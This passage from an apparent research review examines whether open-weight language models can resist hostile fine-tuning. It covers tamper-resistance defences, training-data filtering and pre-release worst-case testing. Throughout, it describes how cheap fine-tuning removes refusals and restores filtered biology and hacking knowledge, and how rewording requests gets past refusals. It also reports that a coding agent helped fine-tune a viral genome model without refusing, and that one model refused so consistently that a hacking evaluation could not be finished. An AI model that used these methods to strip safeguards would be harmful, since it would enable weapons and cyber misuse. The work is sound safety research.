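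Rehearsed attacks cover only a small part of what an attacker can do. In the inventors' own evaluation of TAR, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations on one approach with the same training data. One common kind of fine-tuning largely defeated the defence, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average. The average is a reasonable guide to what happens when honest users fine-tune a model without thinking about safety, but not to what a determined attacker can achieve by making many attempts and keeping the best.

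Small changes in settings also produce very different results. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, varying how strongly each training step changed the weights. The table shows how many steps hostile fine-tuning needed at the fastest setting to raise the biosecurity score above 60%.

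| Defence | Score before the attack | Average steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 48% | 10 |
| Unlearning (ELM, a newer method) | 20% | 20 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |

At the gentlest setting, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps, so testing only that setting would have made TAR look like a success. Rosati and colleagues were comparing these defences with their own new one, which gave them some interest in seeing the others fail, but the lead researcher had also led the work on RepNoise. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, a stronger alternative to all of these methods, lasted 126 steps in the same comparison, though on a different model.

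Some of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Casper and colleagues' figures compare claims counted in training examples with tests counted in training steps, each of which uses a batch of examples. At 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make about 310 steps, so some claims were less impressive than they sounded. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. An early TAR model seemed to do no better than chance on the biosecurity questions, but it got more than 45% right when Qi and colleagues reformatted the same questions and had people read the full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

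Researchers also disagree about how to count a model that stops working. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, scored eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. They define resistance as

∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

where t is the number of steps so far, safety is the error rate on biosecurity questions, and capability is the average score on three general tests. A model scores well only if it stays safe and useful at the same time. The TAR model came last. Its safety averaged 0.92, but its capability averaged only 0.14. An error rate of 92% is much worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many questions.

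The developer could count that as a success, because an attacker who ends up with a broken model has gained nothing. But Hossain and colleagues made a model with TAR harmful with little loss of general ability. They had searched for the most damaging version of each attack, while Dahlgren and Muhamed used mostly fixed settings. The two results are compatible if TAR ruins the model for an attacker who doesn't tune the settings but fails against one who takes the time to search for better ones.

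Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of tampering tested, the range of settings used and the worst result across repeated runs.

### Rehearsing longer attacks

If 64 steps of rehearsal are too few, a developer could simulate a longer attack. TAR makes this expensive because it runs new attacks for every adjustment to the published weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method, PATCHER. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as δ, and then reuses δ for many defensive steps. In each of these, training reduces

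α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L measures how badly the model predicts safe answers, and α sets the balance between the attacked model and the original. The model learns to give safe answers both as it is and with the attacker's changes added.

The paper also offers a mathematical reason to rehearse for longer. A developer who simulates T_train steps when the real attack will take T_test has only an estimate of which way to adjust the weights. For small step sizes η, the relative error in that estimate is at most about

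η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

where M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe how smoothly the model's errors change. The second term disappears when the rehearsal is as long as the real attack. The first does not, so the guarantee still weakens as attacks get longer. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and step size as the simulated one, which is the assumption that caused trouble for TAR.

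The paper reports that, with one set of hostile training data, PATCHER reduced the success rate of attacks on three tests by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to the next-best method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On the first test, attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat TAR and two other specialised defences on all three tests. With another set of hostile data, attacks on PATCHER still succeeded 71.4% of the time on the first test, compared with 76.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The main experiments used a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

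PATCHER seems to be an improvement, but these results come from its inventors, as the early figures for TAR and RepNoise did. The results also vary between datasets, so the defence may depend on how closely the real attack resembles the simulated one.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues approach the problem from the mathematics of training. For ordinary gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights step by step, they start from a standard estimate of the number of steps k that an attacker needs:

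k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε²

Here θ₀ is the published weights, θ\* is the weights the attacker wants, and ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance between them. The attacker stops when the slope of the error falls to ε. L is the curvature, or how sharply that slope can change as the weights move. High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, because larger ones overshoot. Doubling either the curvature or the distance quadruples the estimate.

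A developer has little control over the distance, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, but can change the curvature. The group's own defence, SpecDef, raises it by multiplying the largest singular values of a few weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch its input. Extra layers cancel the added stretching, so the model's answers hardly change, and scores on general tests moved by no more than one percentage point. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected with a large enough multiplier, the model broke down within about ten steps at every setting they tried.

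This model comes close to literally self-destructing, whoever fine-tunes it. A hospital that fine-tuned it on discharge letters would break it just as an attacker would. The developer would therefore give up one of the main reasons to publish weights, which is to let others adapt the model. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could block only some kinds of training.

They also prove that the protection has a low ceiling. Suppose the largest singular value in the defended model is M. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to

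M^(1/k)

by making the model up to about k times larger, where k is now the attacker's choice. If M is a million, tripling the size brings it down to 100. If the developer squares M, the attacker only has to double k to get back to the same point. In a test on a small model with a multiplier of ten million, undoing the defence increased memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a nuisance for an individual and trivial for a well-funded organisation.

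According to Rosati and colleagues, the result applies to any defence that works only by slowing retraining, under assumptions that standard networks roughly satisfy. It does not apply to a model that really lacks the dangerous knowledge, because the attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model.

### Method or principle?

Some researchers think better methods could still succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues call tamper resistance a tractable problem, and found they could fix particular weaknesses in TAR once they knew about them. Casper and colleagues note that each existing defence is trained against a narrow class of attacks, and that training against a wider variety might produce broader resistance. Developers could also run the defensive training for much longer, or begin it during pretraining. Nobody has thoroughly compared the different types of method, so a few years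 of disappointing results on small models do not show that the approach is hopeless.

The opposing view is that the attacker has a permanent advantage, because the developer must fix the weights first and the attacker can then study them and try as many approaches as the budget allows. Casper and colleagues also consider it possible that training after pretraining is fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply. They add that even thousands of hostile training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation of three open-weight models presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that resistance to fine-tuning does not protect a model against other ways of changing its behaviour.

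Defences that only slow retraining seem to face a fundamental limit. Better engineering can increase the work an attacker must do, which may deter people with little skill or money and can prevent honest users from removing safeguards by accident. But the proof by Rosati and colleagues implies that this work grows far more slowly than the strength of the defence, so slowing retraining is a poor way, on its own, to limit a well-funded attacker. It is still unknown whether defences that try to erase knowledge also face a fundamental limit. The retests show that RepNoise and TAR left the knowledge in place, but no one has proved that every method applied after pretraining must do the same.

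## Can a model be kept ignorant of the dangerous subject?

The proof by Rosati and colleagues does not cover a model that never learned the dangerous subject. Developers can try to produce such a model by data filtering, which means removing text or images on that subject before training begins.

### Filtering a language model's training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons as the dangerous subject, and they needed a filter efficient enough to run over hundreds of millions of documents.

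Their filter has two stages. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the dangerous subject, and a simple program searched every training document for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate whether a text was about the subject. For example, the keyword search might flag an article on kitchen hygiene, which the classifier might then clear. Because the classifier handled only flagged documents, it used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

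The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but that 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

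O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biosecurity questions from WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues had also used to test TAR. They found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a second version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

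The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A hospital could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its discharge letters without restoring the knowledge the developer had left out.

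An attack of 10,000 steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing for one such attack at about $50. The number of steps is also an unstable measure of a model's resistance, since the filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked lasted far fewer steps at their fastest setting.

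O'Brien and colleagues expect that obtaining good training material will be the harder part for an attacker. The WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's material needs to be. Filtering may therefore make an attack much harder for someone who has to assemble the data, but hardly any harder for someone who already has it.

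The experiment has other limits. The models were small and weak for their size, handled only text, and had not been trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, but someone trying to make a weapon would also need help troubleshooting laboratory work. Tampering that directly altered the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the stricter version.

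### Dangerous text supplied at the time of use

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

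This weakness matters more as AI systems become able to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can use the same search tool could read the results directly, so the model may provide little uplift. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less convincing about difficult papers, which a capable model might explain or combine for a novice who could not follow them. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for any non-expert who had the abstract, so the models did not have to reason much about what they read.

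### Where filtering did little

The benefit of filtering is hard to see in gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had not had the same cuts. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology once refusals were trained out of both models, but it did not.

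This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because training on half the available biology still exposes a model to most important facts many times. The comparison also concerns the halved datasets and does not isolate the effect of the reused filters. Wallace and colleagues find the result tentatively reassuring, because if removing half the data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. Casper and colleagues take it as a sign that filtering depends heavily on how a developer carries it out, which outsiders can seldom check because developers often do not report how much data they removed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), most of the company's effective safety measures came after pretraining, since filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context.

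Biological sequence models provide a stronger counterexample. They learn from the letters of DNA or proteins as language models learn from text. Evo 2, an open-weight example, was trained on genomes. For safety reasons, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used their BioRiskEval evaluations to test whether fine-tuning could undo that omission. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the sequences of a held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. The model improved much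 less on more distant relatives. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence) by about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

Even before any fine-tuning, Evo 2 contained some useful information about the viruses left out of its training data, possibly because viral genes follow much of the same biochemistry as other genes. Wei and colleagues trained a simple statistical probe to predict the effects of viral mutations from the model's internal activity. The probe's predictions were about as good as those of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

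The recovered ability was modest. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson's summary of the work, reports a correlation of only around 0.2 (1 would be perfect) between the predicted and measured effects of mutations. They consider that far too low for reliable malicious use.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also found partial recovery. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people, then tested whether it could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, a virus absent from all of its training, evade antibodies. They measured how often the model ranked a mutation that evades antibodies above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for an existing specialised tool. It also predicted unfamiliar viral genomes slightly better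 than a control model fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria, but with only 12 genomes in the test, the difference was not statistically significant.

In 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the fine-tuning over a weekend with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, who report the experiment in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, judge the danger to be low because other public models already do better at such tasks. The improvement on unfamiliar viruses again fell short of statistical significance. But the skill needed to undo this kind of filtering is becoming easier to obtain.

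None of these studies could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for ESM-2, a family of protein models, by training versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering was more effective in larger models. As model size increased, the unfiltered models became better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much.

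Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model cost roughly three to six times as much as restoring the 650-million-parameter one. If the cost kept rising with size at that rate, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost only thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars.

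The main difference from *Deep Ignorance* is whether the attacker can get the data, since the computing costs less than $100 in both cases. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but a good collection of text on making weapons may not be. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train, while its public training data cost about $12 billion to produce. They argue for controlling access to dangerous new datasets, which would also make filtering harder to undo. Maiwald and colleagues' results give this some support, since their models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict it well.

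### Finer filters and removable parts

Dropping whole documents is a crude way to filter, because a long article on farming may have one paragraph about a disease, and the filter must either lose the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either hid these from the model or let the model see them without learning to predict them.

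The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents was about as good as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When medical tokens were hidden instead, the equivalent was less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in more distant subjects did not. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, the unlearning method. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model.

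Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but this trend might reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. Even in these small models, a slight rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, though the model would then learn other subjects somewhat less well.

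Another approach tolerates some labelling mistakes by controlling where in the model the dangerous knowledge goes. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved part. For some of the text labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text can change the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

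Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved part too, apparently because that part has already specialised in the subject. In one test, the researchers treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. In another test, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Hostile fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, the same as after strict filtering, but only 50 after RMU. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

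Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the unwanted knowledge into separate modules, which they added for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. The output of each such layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights, and keep the complete model for approved users of a hosted service. One training run would produce both versions.

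Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. To compare the two, they used a ratio:

compute ratio = s(tested model) / s(ordinary model)

Here s is the point in the ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on the subject as well as the model in question. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts such text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. On the removed subjects, the ratio averaged 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Modules separated the subjects better, but a model that matches an ordinary one 60% of the way through training is hardly ignorant. Roland and colleagues suspect that much of a small model's skill at any subject is general knowledge of language. If so, the ratio should fall as models grow, as it did in their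 tests.

They tried to restore the missing abilities with about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of those abilities. They also do not know whether RLHF would weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

### Which abilities can be left out?

All these methods require deciding what to remove and what to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is easiest for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They contrast such knowledge with propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse, which require no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with abuse to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes filtering as apparently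 more effective against help with weapons than against offensive text. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, add that filtering seems durable for entire scientific fields but not for niche topics within them.

The table applies this to the main misuse classes.

| Misuse class | What the ability draws on | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: advice in text | Specialist knowledge in a small share of documents | Filtering lowers scores on proxy questions and resists long retraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | The same holds for frontier models and for practical laboratory help |
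| Biological weapons: sequence models | Patterns in viral sequences, many of them public | Cheap fine-tuning restores some or most of the lost ability (Black and colleagues; Maiwald and colleagues) | Filtering would last longer if attackers could not get the data |
| Chemical weapons | Specialist chemistry | Filtering reduces this knowledge, according to an Anthropic study cited by Roland and colleagues | It resists retraining about as well as in biology |
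| Hacking | Programming, networks and the knowledge defenders use | Removing a module makes a model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers (Roland and colleagues) | A developer cannot remove most hacking ability without harming programming and defence |
| Phishing, fraud and propaganda | Ordinary writing and persuasion | Nothing direct; filtering toxic text gives unreliable protection (O'Brien and colleagues) | A developer cannot leave the ability out of a useful model |
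| Sexual abuse images | The ability to depict people and sexual content | Developers filter out known abuse images, but these studies do not measure the effect | Removing abuse images alone is not enough, because a model can combine what it learned from lawful ones |

Leaving out a scientific subject has a drawback even when it works. Black and colleagues point out that a model with less knowledge of viruses may also be less useful for designing vaccines. But most users of a general model never need advanced virology, and a developer can offer the complete version to those who do. Roland and colleagues' modules would suit this arrangement.

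Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, because repairing a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as exploiting it, and both require the ability to program. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Roland and colleagues' experiment with a cybersecurity module does not answer it, because they measured how well the model predicted research papers, not whether it could break into anything. Their core model also kept its general training in code. A developer could probably leave out collections of ready-made attacks, which might hinder a weak model. A strong programming model could still work out many attacks for itself, especially as an attacker can often show it the software in question, and filtered models have passed tests that gave them the relevant material.

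Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible, with any method, to cleanly separate harmful abilities from useful ones when the two overlap substantially. For phishing and fraud, the overlap is nearly complete. A fake invoice reminder can match a real one word for word, and the only difference may be whether the recipient owes the money, which no classifier can determine from the training text. Even if a developer deleted every known example of a fraudulent email, the model would still learn to write one from the honest emails that remained.

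## How is the worst case measured before release?

A developer that has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, or has filtered its training data, still has to find out how much the model could help a hostile user. Developers usually check by asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, but refusal is the behavior that someone who downloads an open-weight model can most easily change.

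OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on long questions about creating biological threats, on which the company says human experts score roughly 20%. The version prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the experts. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't answer the questions.

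Besides removing a model's refusals, users can connect it to a web browser, run it inside software that splits a long task into parts, let it attempt a task hundreds of times, or teach it more about the relevant subject. A test of the model as released can miss the effects of all these changes. Yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, mid-2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models under these conditions. Meta mentioned evaluations for chemical and biological threats but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported only that Qwen 2.5 rarely complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

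### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist training material and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They easily removed the model's refusals, cutting the refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests.

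They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below that level too.

The table combines the biology results from the study with the human baselines that OpenAI gives in the model card.

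| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Above the baseline of 20% | Below | No clear difference |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | About level | About level with Kimi K2 |
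| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the baseline of 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but would not advance the frontier much.

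The hacking version hardly improved. The researchers tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, its gain was within the margin of error, and it finished three points behind o3. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks to attack, and no model completed any of them without help.

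OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but failed attempts on somebody else's live network would probably expose the attacker.

### How much the test can show

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because o3 was already close to the High level, as METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except the test on published laboratory procedures. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. The retrained model was therefore below the High level, but perhaps not far below it,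 and much of the evidence that it was below came from its trouble with laboratory procedures.

Outsiders cannot tell how far below High the results were, because OpenAI defines High in words and has not published the scores that would reach it. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. In the earlier bound, H(m(W)) < L, OpenAI published its estimates of H but not the numerical value of L.

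METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine, at least partly addressing all six that METR considered most urgent. This is more outside scrutiny than other open-weight developers are known to have arranged, but METR reviewed the method, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether the release was wise.

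Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software. They mostly used one training method. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had already improved results with software that keeps track of a long task and hands parts of it to separate copies of a model. They also did not try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

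The hacking result is probably the most outdated. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Better software around the model can make up for some of these faults, so the model OpenAI released in August 2025 may be more useful to an attacker today than it was in the test, even with the same weights.

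The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. This shortcut makes the comparison between models more cautious, but it does not help show that gpt-oss itself is safe.

### The safety gap

Few developers will spend a million dollars attacking their own model. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, offer a cheaper measure that anyone can apply to a published model. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

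effective dangerous capability = a · c

Here a is the share of questions about a dangerous subject that the model answers correctly, and c is the share of openly harmful requests with which it complies. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

safety gap = a₁ · c₁ − a₀ · c₀

where 0 marks the model as released and 1 the same model without its safeguards.

For biology, *a* comes from the WMDP multiple-choice questions, which models seldom refuse. The researchers also took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gave one. For *c*, they had another language model generate requests about biological weapons, kept the 283 that an automated filter did not label safe, and used StrongREJECT to judge whether the tested model had complied.

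They applied the measure to five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% before the safeguards were removed and reached up to 95% afterwards. The following example uses compliance rates of 5% and 95% for both the smallest and the largest model.

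| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028 | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.043 |
| Safeguards removed | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.523 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

The two models look almost equally harmless as released, but the larger one scores far higher without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap in Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, complied much more often than the rest even before anyone modified it.

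Removing the safeguards hardly changes accuracy, so the gap is roughly a · (c₁ − c₀). If refusals can be removed about equally well at every model size, c₁ − c₀ is nearly constant, and the gap grows because larger models are more accurate.

The true growth may be steeper than the example suggests. A model that knew no biology could still answer 46% of the WMDP questions correctly by always choosing the longest option, a shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues found. If it complied 95% of the time, it would score 0.44, so most of the small model's 0.523 may not reflect knowledge of biology.

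The product has other weaknesses. It multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by compliance on harmful ones, so it overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on the harmful ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accepted this compromise because a public set of truly dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be a hazard. The measure also ignores the quality of the writing. One way of removing safeguards made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, while another left them about as good as before. The measure covers only what a model already knows, whereas OpenAI's test also tried to add new abilities.

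A small gap can also appear in both incapable and dangerous models. A model that never learned the subject has a small gap because it scores low even without safeguards. A model that complies with every request from the start has no gap because it has no safeguards to remove, yet it is as dangerous as a model whose safeguards have been removed. The score without safeguards is therefore more useful than the gap for deciding whether to publish.

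### Models with little to remove

Some leading open-weight models are close to the second case. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

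A US government test had more mixed results. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. But it refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly available tricks for getting round refusals had little effect. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese ones.

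So Z.ai had evidently done some refusal training. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, included no stated criminal purpose. The safeguard seems to depend much more on how a request is worded than on the work requested, so a hacker could avoid it by not mentioning the crime. That takes no fine-tuning, so the difficulty of tampering with this model hardly matters for this kind of misuse.

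CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' external filters switched on, as ordinary customers would encounter them. Some of the difference from GLM-5.2 may therefore come from filters that would not have protected the models if those developers had published their weights. CAISI also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

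GLM-5.2 is not an isolated case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards largely did not impede its evaluations of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. Practice may be changing slightly. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is long enough to run a set of evaluations but leaves little time to retrain the model if the results are bad.

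### What a count of training steps measures

Where a model does have safeguards, Casper and colleagues doubt that the number of training steps needed to undo them amounts to a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of steps can be quick and cheap. A rough formula shows why. The cost of an attack is about

n · p + D + S

where n is the number of steps, p is the price of the computing for each step, D is the cost of obtaining suitable training material, and S is the cost of skilled work, including failed attempts. A step count gives only n.

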